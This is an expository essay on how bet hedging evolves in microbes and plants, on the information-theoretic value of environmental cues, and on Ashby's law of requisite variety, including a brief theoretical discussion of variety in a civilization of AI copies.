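In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (2009), Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues saw bet hedging evolve in bacteria that had shown no sign of it. They started 12 lines from a single genotype of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and alternated them between still and shaken flasks for 16 rounds. Colonies of this bacterium look different when it adapts to different conditions.

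At each transfer, cells that formed the same kind of colony as the founder of that round were excluded, however well they had grown, and a single colony of a new type founded the next round. Excluding the founder's type favored new types, and starting from a single colony meant that a new type did not have to compete with its relatives after the transfer. Beaumont and colleagues compare the procedure to an immune system, which learns to recognize the common form of a microbe and leaves rare forms to start again.

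The lines survived each of the first eight rounds because a new mutant took over. In the ninth, two of the 12 lines produced a genotype that switched at random between translucent and opaque colonies. Because it kept producing both types, it passed every transfer for the remaining seven rounds. None of the 12 control lines, which the team selected to keep the original colony form, evolved switching.

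The team sequenced one of the two switching genotypes and found nine mutations. The last to arise was a change of one DNA letter in *carB*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make the amino acid arginine and the building blocks of DNA. Putting this mutation into the genotype's immediate ancestor caused switching, and removing it from the genotype stopped the switching.

The earlier mutations still mattered. The *carB* change caused switching in both strains, but it reduced fitness in the original bacterium and increased it in the immediate ancestor. When the experimenters replayed one round, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 from the original bacterium.

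*Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution* (Gallie, Libby and colleagues, 2015) later explained how a one-letter mutation could have this effect. The mutation lowers the cell's supply of a molecule called UTP, which cells use either to make DNA or to build a sticky outer capsule. When UTP is relatively plentiful, the cell makes DNA and has no capsule. When it is scarcer, the cell diverts resources to the capsule. The mutation brings cells close to the point where small chance fluctuations determine which of the two happens. The new hedge uses a switching point that already existed in the original bacterium.

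This experiment shows that random switching can evolve quickly, and that it kept the genotype going once it had appeared. But the single-colony bottleneck removed the usual disadvantage of hedging. Beaumont and colleagues accept that without the bottleneck, faster-growing genotypes that did not switch would have eliminated the switching one. Rainey and colleagues add that the experiment suggests, but does not prove, that the two transfer rules caused switching to evolve. They cite mathematical work by Libby and Rainey in which a rare switching type could invade a non-switching population under such rules, even when switching slowed its growth. Other attempts to evolve switching have failed, including one in which *Salmonella* went through seven bouts of alternating selection.

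### Contingency loci

Some disease-causing bacteria switch through mutation instead. *Haemophilus influenzae*, a major cause of meningitis, has short DNA sequences repeated several times in or near genes that affect its interactions with the host. The machinery that copies DNA tends to slip on such repeats and add or drop a copy, which can turn a gene on or off. These places, called contingency loci, mutate often while most of the genome stays stable, so a few founding cells soon have descendants with many combinations of active genes. Some of those descendants may escape an immune response that recognizes the rest.

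The usual definitions of bet hedging require a genetically identical population, but contingency loci do not quite fit because the descendants differ in their DNA. However, the changes are frequent and reversible, and the founding cell's DNA makes them likely, so in practice the locus works much like a programmed hedge.

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, evolved something very similar in *P. fluorescens*. They required four groups of eight bacterial lineages to alternate between a type that forms a mat on the surface of the liquid and a type that does not. Each change required a new mutation. When a lineage failed to produce the required type in time, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a successful one, so lineages competed on their ability to mutate in the right direction.

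One group completed 80 of these changes over a three-year experiment. Its lineages at first changed through mutations in many genes, but later mostly through mutations in a single regulatory gene, which accounted for 306 of 520 changes. In most of those cases, the mutation added or removed one copy of a seven-letter DNA sequence. Cells read a gene's letters in threes, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and disable the gene. Removing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does adding two more, because 21 is a multiple of three.

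More copies made slips more common. A lineage with six copies mutated at this spot more than 10,000 times as often as the original bacterium, though its mutation rate elsewhere had not risen. The share of changes that failed fell from 26% to 10%. If those rates applied independently to each change, a lineage's chance of surviving ten changes in a row would rise from about 5% to about 35%.

Only one of the four groups found this solution. Two others evolved mutation rates 300 to 350 times higher across the whole genome, a cruder method that also multiplies harmful mutations. All the lineages in the fourth group died at the 48th change. Barnett and colleagues report that every group would have died out early if successful lineages had not replaced failed ones. The work therefore shows what selection among many lineages can produce, whereas a single lineage with no others to replace it would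 have had to find the solution before its first failure.

### Shocks outside a lineage's past

In all these cases, the hedge deals with a kind of change that the lineage had met repeatedly. Barnett and colleagues state that selection can refine a lineage's capacity to adapt, provided that the same challenges recur. The DNA repeat they observed readily switches one gene on and off, but it would not help a bacterium that needed a different gene.

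Beaumont and colleagues came close to testing what happens when the challenge changes. They put their switching genotype through the same regime again, but stopped accepting its translucent and opaque colonies as new. It lost every time to mutants with other colony forms, and some of those mutants did not switch. The genotype switched only between the two excluded forms, so survival depended on new mutations.

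A hedge can still protect against something new if its protection is general. Slow growth may be one example, since it is associated with surviving an antibiotic in *E. coli* and heat in yeast, and Levy and colleagues note signs that it helps cells survive stress more broadly. Selection by an immune system can also favour variants simply because they are new. In Libby and Rainey's model, switching types did well even when their variants were poor in every respect except being different. That advantage lasts only while the danger targets the common type, which a flood or a poison does not.

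Bet hedging can also disappear during calm periods, because a run of wet years favours any mutant of the mixed genotype that makes only the wet form. Using the fitness figures given earlier for the mixed plant and the wet-year specialist, the mutant's numbers grow by about 23% relative to the mixed genotype in each wet year. If it started at one plant in a million, it would be as common as the mixed genotype after about 68 wet years in a row.

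Bacteria lose other evolved responses in a similar way. *E. coli* in the gut often meets the sugar maltose soon after lactose, and wild strains begin to prepare for maltose when they detect lactose. *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* describes how strains lose this preparation when grown in the laboratory, where the sequence no longer occurs. The preparation is a response to a cue, not a hedge, but the example shows how a lineage can lose a defence it no longer uses.

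Raghu, Smith and Simons (2026), in *Avoiding dead ends*, tested one possible explanation of how hedges against rare events survive, which is that lineages exposed to rare shocks evolve constraints that make the hedge harder to lose. They grew eight lines of heat-tolerant yeast with a severe heat shock about every eight generations, and then continued the same lines with a shock about every fifty. Yeast from the end of each phase then spent 150 generations without any shocks. They measured heat tolerance as the share of cells that survived 75 minutes at 54 °C. As they had predicted, yeast from the second phase kept its heat tolerance better. But that yeast had also been under selection for longer, because the second phase followed the first, and this may have contributed. A shock every fifty generations is also much more frequent than a disaster that comes once in ten thousand.

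Climate change is altering how often desert annuals face drought. According to The American Naturalist's (2025) description of work by Cuello and colleagues, these plants are especially exposed to climate change because they already live with extreme heat and drought, although their existing strategies, including delayed germination, may make them more resilient. A seed bank still protects against drought when droughts become more common, but the fraction of seeds that germinates may no longer be the best one. In the earlier example, each seedling yields ten seeds in a good year, and germinating 78% of seeds was best when four years in five were good. If only two years in five were good, a lineage that kept to 78% would shrink by about 7% a year, while one that germinated a third of its seeds would grow by about 36%.

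## How much diversity a good forecast can replace

If the seeds of a desert annual could detect whether a good or bad year was coming, the plant would not need to hedge. Every seed would germinate before a good year and stay dormant before a bad one. Biologists call this plasticity, which means that one genotype produces different phenotypes in response to an environmental cue. Unlike a hedging lineage, a plastic one produces only the form that suits the conditions the cue predicts. It loses fewer offspring, but it needs a reliable cue, enough time to respond, and the ability to produce a suitable form. For example, even a perfect frost warning would not help a plant that cannot produce a frost-hardy form.

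Most cues are only partly reliable, and the best response to them combines plasticity with hedging. *Transgenerational plasticity and bet-hedging*, by Joschinski and Bonte, uses aphids as an example. Aphids reproduce asexually all summer, but frost kills them, so before it arrives they must produce offspring that can overwinter. In the example, an asexual aphid leaves four offspring if the weather stays mild and 0.1 on average if winter comes, while an overwintering one leaves one either way. If the chance of winter is 50%, the best share of overwintering offspring is 61%. The best share rises to 90% when the chance is 70%, and falls to less than a fifth when it is 20%.

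Aphids judge the season mainly by the length of the night. If winter always began when nights reached 14 hours, every mother could switch completely on that date. Because winter begins earlier in some years than in others, mothers do better to raise the overwintering share gradually as nights lengthen. The less closely the start of winter follows night length, the more gradual the change should be.

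### What uncertainty costs

Information theory gives an exact measure of how much hedging a cue can replace. The simplest case is a harsher version of the plant example. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and no year affects the next. The wet form multiplies by 4 in a wet year and leaves no offspring in a dry one, and the dry form does the reverse.

A lineage with only one form has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting ten years. If it makes both forms in equal numbers, half its plants die every year and the other half multiply by 4, so the population doubles. A lineage with perfect foresight would make only the right form each year and grow fourfold. Joschinski and Bonte use the same yields and point out that the even mix is not strictly bet hedging, because every mix has the same arithmetic mean yield of 2. If the dry form multiplied by 3.9 instead of 4, the even mix would sacrifice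 a little average yield and would count as bet hedging.

The difference between fourfold and twofold growth is the cost of not knowing the weather. Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty. If *p* is the probability of each possible state of the environment, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means adding up over all the states. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit, two states with odds of 90 to 10 have 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy rises with the number of possible states and is highest when they are all equally likely.

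Entropy also determines roughly how many histories a lineage has to be ready for. If wet and dry years are equally common, the most typical ten-year histories have five of each, which can be ordered in 252 ways. If only one year in ten is dry, the most typical histories have a single dry year, and there are only ten of them. Over a long period of *N* years, the number of likely histories is roughly 2 to the power *N* × *H*.

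Over *N* years there are 2ᴺ equally likely histories, and the even mix spreads its family lines equally across all of them. Only the lines that had the right form every year survive, which is one in 2ᴺ. Those lines have multiplied by 4ᴺ, so the whole population has multiplied by 2ᴺ, which means it doubles each year.

Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, derive the general rule for specialists that survive only in their own environment. Suppose a lineage gives each form a share *x*, and each form multiplies by *d* in its own environment. With logarithms to base 2, which measure growth in doublings per generation, the long-run growth rate is

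Σ p log₂(xd) = Σ p log₂ d − H − D

The first term on the right is the growth rate with perfect foresight. *H* is the entropy of the environment, and *D* is a penalty for betting on the wrong odds:

D = Σ p log₂(p/x)

The penalty, which information theorists call relative entropy, is zero when each form's share equals the probability of its environment and positive for any other mix. Matching shares to probabilities is therefore best, whatever the yields. If the wet form multiplied by 40 instead of 4, the best mix would still be equal numbers of both forms. In Cohen's seed model, the best fraction to germinate only approached the probability of a good year, because dormant seeds survive good years as well as bad ones and so are not pure specialists.

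Small errors in the odds slow growth only slightly. A lineage that makes 70% wet forms when the true odds are even loses 0.13 bits and grows by a factor of 1.83 a year instead of 2. At 90% it loses 0.74 bits and grows by a factor of only 1.2. Above about 93% it shrinks. At 100% the loss is infinite, as it is whenever a lineage makes none of the form that some possible year requires.

### What a cue is worth

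*A new interpretation of information rate* (Kelly, 1956) linked information to growth using the example of a gambler who receives tips about a chance event over an unreliable wire while bets are still open. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the wire carries information. To reach that rate, the gambler must divide the stake according to how likely each outcome is, given the tip, and reinvest the winnings every time.

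Mutual information measures how much a cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. It is the environment's entropy before the cue minus its average entropy after the cue. In the plant example, suppose all the seeds receive the same cue, and it is right 90% of the time whichever kind of year is coming. Uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

The best response is to make 90% wet forms and 10% dry forms after a cue for rain, and the reverse after a cue for drought. The population then multiplies by 3.6 when the cue is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong. Its long-run growth factor is 3.6^0.9 × 0.4^0.1 = 2.89, or 2^0.53 times the original factor of 2. The cue therefore raises the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor by 0.53, which is exactly the cue's mutual information with the environment in bits.

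If every plant followed this cue, the first wrong cue would kill the whole population. The arithmetic mean of its yearly growth factor would still be higher than the mix's, at 3.6 compared with 3.28, because the population would multiply by 4 in nine years out of ten.

| Cue is right | Mutual information (bits) | Best share for the other form | Growth factor with the best mix | Chance of lasting 20 years if every plant follows the cue |
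|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 2.00 | about 1 in a million |
| 70% | 0.12 | 30% | 2.17 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 10% | 2.89 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.92 | 1% | 3.78 | 82% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 100% |

The best share for the other form is the probability that the cue is wrong. A 90% accurate cue lets the lineage reduce that share from half to a tenth, and a 99% accurate cue to a hundredth. The share stays above zero as long as the cue can fail and the wrong form means death.

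A lineage can also have a cue without any sensor. Suppose each year has a 90% chance of being like the one before. All the plants alive after a wet year are wet forms, so a plant's own form is a record of last year's weather. If each plant makes 90% of its offspring like itself and 10% the other form, the lineage again grows by 2.89 a year. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) shows that such inherited information is worth the mutual information between successive environments. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed experiment that could test the idea without living things. It would put self-copying molecules in a flow reactor and vary the light, with weak light favouring some molecules and strong light favouring others. The mix left from one period would serve as a memory in the next.

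### Shared and individual errors

The calculation so far assumes that a misleading cue misleads every plant. A rainstorm followed by drought could mislead all the seeds in a valley. But a single seed can also misread a cue that its neighbours read correctly.

Suppose each seed always follows its own cue, which is right about the coming year 90% of the time, independently of the other seeds' cues. Like independent seedling deaths in Cohen's model, these errors average out in a large population, which multiplies by about 3.6 every year. The shared cue was just as reliable, but the best possible growth with it was 2.89. The lineage grows faster with independent errors because they vary the seeds' behaviour within each year, which hedges its bets.

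Rivoire and Leibler prove that a population grows at least as fast when noise affects individuals separately as when the same amount of noise affects them all at once. The gain in growth can even exceed the information that any one individual has, because the population as a whole has, in effect, more information than any of its members. Each seed's judgement carries 0.53 bits about the year, but growth rises from 2 to 3.6, a gain of 0.85 bits.

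### When the wrong form survives

Few organisms are pure specialists. If a plant with the wrong form replaces itself instead of dying, an even mix of the two forms multiplies by 2.5 every year, and a population with perfect foresight still multiplies by 4. A perfect cue then raises the growth rate by only 0.68 bits a year, although it removes a full bit of uncertainty. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the population grows fastest when every plant follows it. Its long-run growth factor is then 3.48 a year, and keeping any share of the other form would lower it.

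The worse a mistake is, the more reliable a cue must be to replace diversity completely. In Rivoire and Leibler's analysis of two forms with symmetrical yields, a single form is best when the odds in favour of its environment at least equal the ratio of its yield in the right environment to its yield in the wrong one. With yields of 4 and 1, the odds must be at least 4 to 1, so a cue that is right at least 80% of the time makes hedging unnecessary. If the yield in the wrong environment is 0.1, the cue must be right at least 97.6% of the time, and if it is 0.01, at least 99.75%. These figures assume that the population is large enough to survive such losses. If the wrong form leaves nothing, only a perfect cue is enough.

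Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that when all individuals receive the same cue, its value can never exceed its mutual information with the environment, whatever the yields. Its value can also be much lower, and Bergstrom and Lachmann, in an earlier paper also called *The fitness value of information*, note that a weak cue is worth nothing if it would not change what the organism does. Suppose 95% of years are wet, an organism of the wrong form only replaces itself, and a cue is right 70% of the time. A warning of drought then raises the chance of a dry year only from 5% to 11%, so the lineage still does best with wet forms alone. Mutual information also doesn't measure relevance. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues observe that the time of sunrise on Mars carries as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, but few if any species on Earth could use it.

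Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, extend the link to more realistic populations, in which individuals with the wrong form can survive and switching takes time. They measure how much information a population's mix of forms carries about the current environment, not how much a cue carries. If the overall share of each form and each environment stays fixed, more of this information always means faster growth, but each further bit adds less. For example, if two environments are equally common, a population may have equal overall numbers of two forms, each of which grows at one rate in its own environment and more slowly in the other. Raising the share of individuals with the right form from 50% to 75% then takes 0.19 bits and achieves half the possible gain in growth. Going from 90% to 100% takes 0.47 bits and achieves only the last fifth.

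Some information may make no difference to survival. Bartlett and colleagues describe simulated foragers with noise added to their food sensors. Noise up to a threshold did not shorten the foragers' expected lifetime, but beyond it survival declined steadily.

### The cost and speed of sensing

Sensing reduces a lineage's growth, so a sensor is worthwhile only if the benefit of its cue more than makes up for that loss. In the plant example, a sensor that provides the 90% cue is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly growth factor by less than 31%, because a larger loss would bring 2.89 below 2. For a perfect sensor, the limit is 50%.

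An organism usually has to maintain a sensor all the time, even if the environment rarely changes. Comparing two kinds of microbe in an environment that alternates between two states shows why this matters. In each state, the right form grows at a rate of 1 per hour and the wrong form does not grow. Sensing microbes detect each change, and cells with the wrong form switch to the right one at a rate of 1 per hour. Random switchers have no sensor. If each state lasts a long time, their best switching rate is one divided by the state's average duration, so they switch about as often as the environment does.

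Random switching loses growth because some cells switch to the wrong form while conditions are steady, and because after each change in the environment the few cells that already have the right form need time to outgrow the rest. If each state of the environment lasts 100 hours on average, these losses add up to about 4.9 hours of growth per change, while the sensing microbes lose about 0.7 hours because they take time to respond. The sensor saves 4.2 hours in every 100, so it is worthwhile if it reduces growth by less than 4.2%. If each state lasts 10,000 hours, random switching loses about 9.5 hours per change and the sensor saves 8.8, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces growth by less than 0.09%.

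The sensor's value also depends on entropy. If eight states were equally likely to come next, random switchers would lose about another 2.1 hours of growth per change because they would have to keep cells ready for all eight, so the sensor would be worth correspondingly more.

Sensing is therefore most useful when changes are frequent and varied, while random switching is most useful when they are rare. This may be why *E. coli* senses sugars it often encounters but seems to rely on randomly formed persisters to survive antibiotics, which may be rare in its natural surroundings.

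A population must also respond before conditions change again. Suppose the environment flips at random between two equally common states, and individuals with the wrong form switch to the right one at a steady rate. If they switch ten times as fast as the environment changes, they have the right form 92% of the time. If they switch only a tenth as fast as the environment changes, they have it 52% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

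Yang, Kocher and Dill (2025), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments*, generalize this result by dividing long-run growth exactly into two parts. The first, generalism, depends only on how common each environment and each form is overall. The second, tracking, is the extra growth from changing forms to match the environment. They compare generalism to wearing a versatile jacket in all weathers, and tracking to changing outfits with the weather. With two environments, the gain from tracking is proportional to the product of the shares of time spent in each. That product is 0.25 when the environments are equally common but only about 0.01 when one takes up 99% of the time. The gain also vanishes when the environment changes very quickly. Tracking does not always require a sensor, because the form that is fitter in the current environment outgrows the other and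 becomes a larger share of the population.

### When a cue stops being reliable

A cue can become less reliable while the organism's response to it stays the same. For example, a warming climate can delay the first frost without changing the length of the nights. The lineage's response to the cue then incurs the penalty for wrong odds. The table below shows how the yearly growth factor of the earlier plant, whose wrong forms leave no descendants, changes as a shared cue becomes less reliable.

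| Cue is actually right | Mix suited to a 99% cue | Mix suited to a 90% cue | Even mix, ignoring the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.78 | 3.52 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 2.89 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

A lineage adapted to a cue that was 99% reliable would do better to ignore it once its reliability fell below about 85%. If reliability fell to 50%, the population would shrink by 60% in a typical year, even though it would still produce both forms in the proportions that used to be ideal. The more reliable the cue has been, the smaller the share of the form the cue doesn't call for, and the greater the damage when the cue fails.

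The decline may also be hard to notice at first. If a 99% cue became only 90% reliable, it would still have a 35% chance of being right ten years in a row. A lineage could protect itself by keeping more of the other form than the cue's record seems to justify. Using the 90-to-10 mix with a 99% cue would reduce its growth factor by about 7% while the cue stayed reliable. If the cue's reliability then fell to 70%, the population would still grow by 86% a year, whereas with the 99-to-1 mix it would not grow.

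## Ashby's law of requisite variety

A good forecast helps an organism only if the organism has a suitable response to it. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the smallest number of responses that can cope with a given set of disturbances. Variety here means the number of distinguishable states or responses.

The law is about regulation, which means keeping essential conditions, such as an animal's temperature or blood volume, within the limits that allow survival. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, contrasted a tortoise with a fencer. The tortoise's shell blunts many kinds of blows and bites while the tortoise does nothing. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust with a suitable movement. If every parry succeeds, the fencer's blood volume stays much as it would have been without a duel. The law applies to this active defence, and whatever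 chooses the responses is the regulator.

### A game of rows and columns

Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, and the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator wins if the system can survive it. The invented table below has nine disturbances, three responses (X, Y and Z) and nine possible outcomes (a to i).

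| Disturbance | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | e |
| 2 | d | a | f |
| 3 | e | f | a |
| 4 | b | e | d |
| 5 | f | b | g |
| 6 | g | h | b |
| 7 | c | g | h |
| 8 | h | c | i |
| 9 | i | i | c |

The law assumes only that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. In the table, no letter appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always plays X gets nine different outcomes, one for each disturbance.

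A regulator that responds to disturbances 1 to 9 with X, Y, Z, X, Y, Z, X, Y, Z gets only the outcomes a, b and c. No regulator with three responses can get fewer, in this table or in any other that meets the assumption. Each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it can result from at most three disturbances, and two outcomes could cover at most six of the nine. In general, if there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* different outcomes remain.

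How many responses the regulator needs depends on which outcomes the system can survive. If only outcome a is survivable, the regulator above can deal only with disturbances 1, 2 and 3, and it would need at least nine responses to deal with every disturbance. If a, b and c are all survivable, three responses are enough. Ashby gave the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in light and distance. The camera needs at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out equally dense and sharp.

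Having enough responses does not guarantee success. If the three columns had no outcomes in common, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome, whichever responses the regulator chose.

### The law in bits

With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Nine disturbances have a variety of 3.17 bits and three responses have 1.58 bits, so at least 1.58 bits of variety remain in the outcomes, which means at least three different outcomes are possible. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety".

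Counting gives a daily disturbance the same weight as one that comes once a century. Ashby also proved a version that takes probabilities into account by using entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the discussion of cues. Let *D* be the disturbance, *R* the response and *E* the outcome, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. The assumption about columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that for a given response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Learning the response cannot make the outcome more uncertain on average, so H(E) is at least H(E|R) and therefore at least H(D|R). Writing H(D|R) out in full gives

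H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The middle term represents the regulator's ignorance of the right response. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, credits it to the systems theorist Arvid Aulin, although the term already appears in Ashby's 1956 proof. If the nine disturbances are equally likely and the regulator picks X, Y or Z at random, H(R|D) is 1.58 bits, which cancels H(R), so the responses remove no uncertainty. A regulator that picks the intended response 80% of the time and each of the others 10% can remove at most 0.66 bits instead of 1.58.

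Extra responses therefore help a regulator only if it can match them to the right disturbances. By this measure, a regulator that has nine responses but can only narrow the right one down to three, and picks among those at random, can do no better than a regulator with three responses and no uncertainty about which to use. "Ignorance" is a slightly misleading name for H(R|D), which measures inconsistency. A regulator that always makes the same wrong response to the same disturbance has an H(R|D) of zero.

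The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between disturbance and response. A regulator can reduce uncertainty about the outcomes by at most the information its responses carry about the disturbances, much as a shared cue can raise a lineage's growth rate by at most the information it carries about the environment. *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (Ashby, 1958) relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem that a correction channel can remove only as much noise from a message as its capacity allows.

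This connection makes it possible to estimate what a regulator can handle. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second, and faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any given second. The dangers amount to at most 10 bits a second and the nerve carries 2,000, so the nerve does not limit the insect's defence. In another, a ship's bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. If this is normally enough to keep the ship safe, then the gusts, traffic and shoals that need a response normally amount to no more than about 6.3 bits a second. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies the same limit to AI agents. An agent that cannot acquire and pass on corrective information fast enough will fail, even if its decision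 rule is sound and it has ample power to act.

The regulator in the game also learns about the disturbance before the outcome is settled. A mouse that sees a cat coming may reach its hole before the cat strikes, but a thermostat in a water bath responds to a cold flask only after the water has started to cool. Regulation that relies on errors in this way is always imperfect, because a thermostat that prevented every error would have nothing to respond to. A slight chill does a water bath no harm, but a regulator that responds only to errors is useless where the first error is fatal.

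### Buffering

Often the assumption about columns fails, because several disturbances lead to the same outcome even if the regulator does nothing. Ashby allowed for this by letting each outcome appear up to *k* times in a column, which lowers the minimum by log *k*. If *k* is 3 in the nine-disturbance game, a regulator with three responses might be able to hold the outcome constant. Later writers call this effect buffering and write it as *K*, so the full law is

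H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

The tortoise's shell and a town's grain store are both buffers. Until the grain runs out, the town has the same supply of bread after good and bad harvests. The generalist plant in the bet-hedging example also relied on buffering, since its one form did equally well in wet and dry years.

People often state the law without this term, as a rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this stronger rule is false in general. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons has only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. It still copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity, because blind movement is normally enough to bring it somewhere better.

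*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) identifies similar exceptions in a simple case where a challenge takes one of two forms with equal probability. A regulator with no information about the challenge can succeed at most half the time. This limit doesn't apply if the challenge is predictable, if the regulator already has the information, or if one response works against both forms.

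### Disturbances of different sizes

A system can have enough variety in total but too little at a particular scale. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, define the scale of a behaviour as the number of components that take part in it. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, give the example of an army of ants. Each ant can move in its own way, so the army may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings, but it cannot move a large object unless many ants act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore measure variety separately at each scale.

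In the multi-scale version of the law, each part of a system needs a distinct response to every condition around it that calls for one. The thermostats in two rooms must be able to switch independently if the rooms need heat at unrelated times, but must switch together if the rooms always need heat at the same time. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply the same reasoning to government. A single national education policy will not work if every town has different needs, and letting each town set its own policy on international trade would be just as ineffective.

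To calculate variety by scale, they split a system into more and more parts and add up the variety of each part taken separately. Behaviour shared between parts is then counted more than once, and the amount the total grows at each step is the variety at that scale. Suppose a system has four on-off switches, of which two always match and the other two are independent. Together they have 3 bits of variety, so the variety at scale 1 is 3 bits. If the system is split in half with the matching switches in different halves, each half has 2 bits. The total rises to 4 bits, so the variety at scale 2 is 1 bit. Further splits add nothing, so the variety at larger scales is zero.

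Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that a system that matches its environment must have at least as much variety as the environment at every scale, provided that both are divided into parts in the same way. When two parts of the environment vary together, the parts of the system that deal with them must share at least as much information as those two parts share. Even a system with more variety than its environment at every scale may not match it, because its responses could still be the wrong ones.

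They also prove that the figures for all the scales add up to the sum of the components' individual varieties. They illustrate this with a leader and six subordinates, each of whom makes three independent choices that can be counted as one bit each. The table shows three ways of organizing such a group.

| Arrangement | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at each scale from 2 to 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the leader's three choices | 3 | 3 | 21 |
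| Everyone copies one choice and makes the other two alone | 15 | 1 | 21 |
| Everyone makes all three choices alone | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Coordination on large tasks therefore reduces freedom on small ones. The group that always copies its leader can commit all seven members to any of eight joint actions, but it cannot deal with seven separate local problems at once. The fully independent group can deal with local problems but acts together only by chance. The total variety is fixed only as long as each member's own variety is fixed, so members with more skills could give the group more variety on both large and small tasks.

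Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also consider exact replicas, which are subsystems that always behave identically. Adding replicas extends a system's variety to larger scales without increasing that variety. A thousand workers who always do the same thing have the variety of one worker, applied to tasks a thousand times as large. Copies of one mind that behave differently because their local conditions differ are not replicas in this sense, since the theorem concerns identical behaviour rather than identical design.

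Layers of control can also make up for weak regulators. In the nine-disturbance game, a second regulator could treat the three remaining outcomes as its own disturbances and, with three responses of its own, might reduce them to one. *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993) quotes Aulin's conclusion that more hierarchy can compensate "to a certain extent" for a lack of regulatory ability. The compensation is limited because each added level also worsens regulation overall, as Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy* notes.

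### Many skills or many minds

Ashby's law sets a minimum for the regulator's repertoire, no matter how the responses are divided among individuals. Nine specialists with one skill each might deal with nine disturbances, but so might a single mind with nine skills, or a million copies of that mind. Both the specialists and the copies have to recognize each disturbance and respond in time. A uniform AI civilization could therefore satisfy the law. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* claims that plurality makes human civilization resilient, but this does not follow from requisite variety, so the claim needs support from evidence about shared failures.

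Bet hedging uses individual differences to buffer a lineage as a whole, without anyone having to identify the disturbance before it strikes. A lineage that makes equal numbers of wet and dry forms every year uses the same column every time. In the earlier example, its population doubles whether the year is wet or dry, so that column has the same outcome in both rows. Ashby's regulator, by contrast, has to detect the row before it can choose the right column. Identical minds could also hedge if they assigned different responses to different copies in advance.

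The law also covers only the disturbances in the table. A regulator with nine suitable responses to nine known disturbances meets the requirement, but a tenth disturbance may still destroy it. Principia Cybernetica recommends maximizing internal variety because the number of possible disturbances is unlimited. This may be good advice, since a larger repertoire is more likely to contain a response that happens to work, but it goes beyond the law. Nine more responses to heat would not help against a flood. They would also take resources to maintain and make the right response harder to pick.

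*Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do and may be much smaller. A heater might be powerful enough to keep a room warm in a blizzard, but if its owner has capped its output to save fuel, the room will still get cold. The paper calls this a lack of "variety of thought", because the system rules out an action it is physically able to take. Other things can also limit effective variety. In 2014 the Swiss air force had working fighter aircraft but operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident occurred outside those hours.

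*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that a system's effective variety must match the disturbances it faces. For a civilization of copies, a list of everything the design can do would overstate its protection. If the design has nine skills but its training or rules exclude six of them in an emergency, it has three responses, and adding more copies will not restore the other six. The paper also describes a trade-off between variety and alignment, which it defines as how well the goals of a system's parts fit the goals of the whole. Rules that keep the parts aligned usually reduce what they can do. A delivery company that gave its drivers unlimited discretion would gain flexibility, but the drivers might use it against the company's interests. The supervisors of a uniform civilization would face the same trade-off whenever they decided how far a copy could depart from standard practice.

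### Loose applications to organizations and societies

The law has long been used in management. Achterbergh and Vriens explain in *Beer and De Sitter* that Stafford Beer's viable system model, which consultants and researchers use to diagnose and design organizations, draws on it. But *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's papers, says that many references to the law have only a tenuous connection to what Ashby wrote, or distort it.

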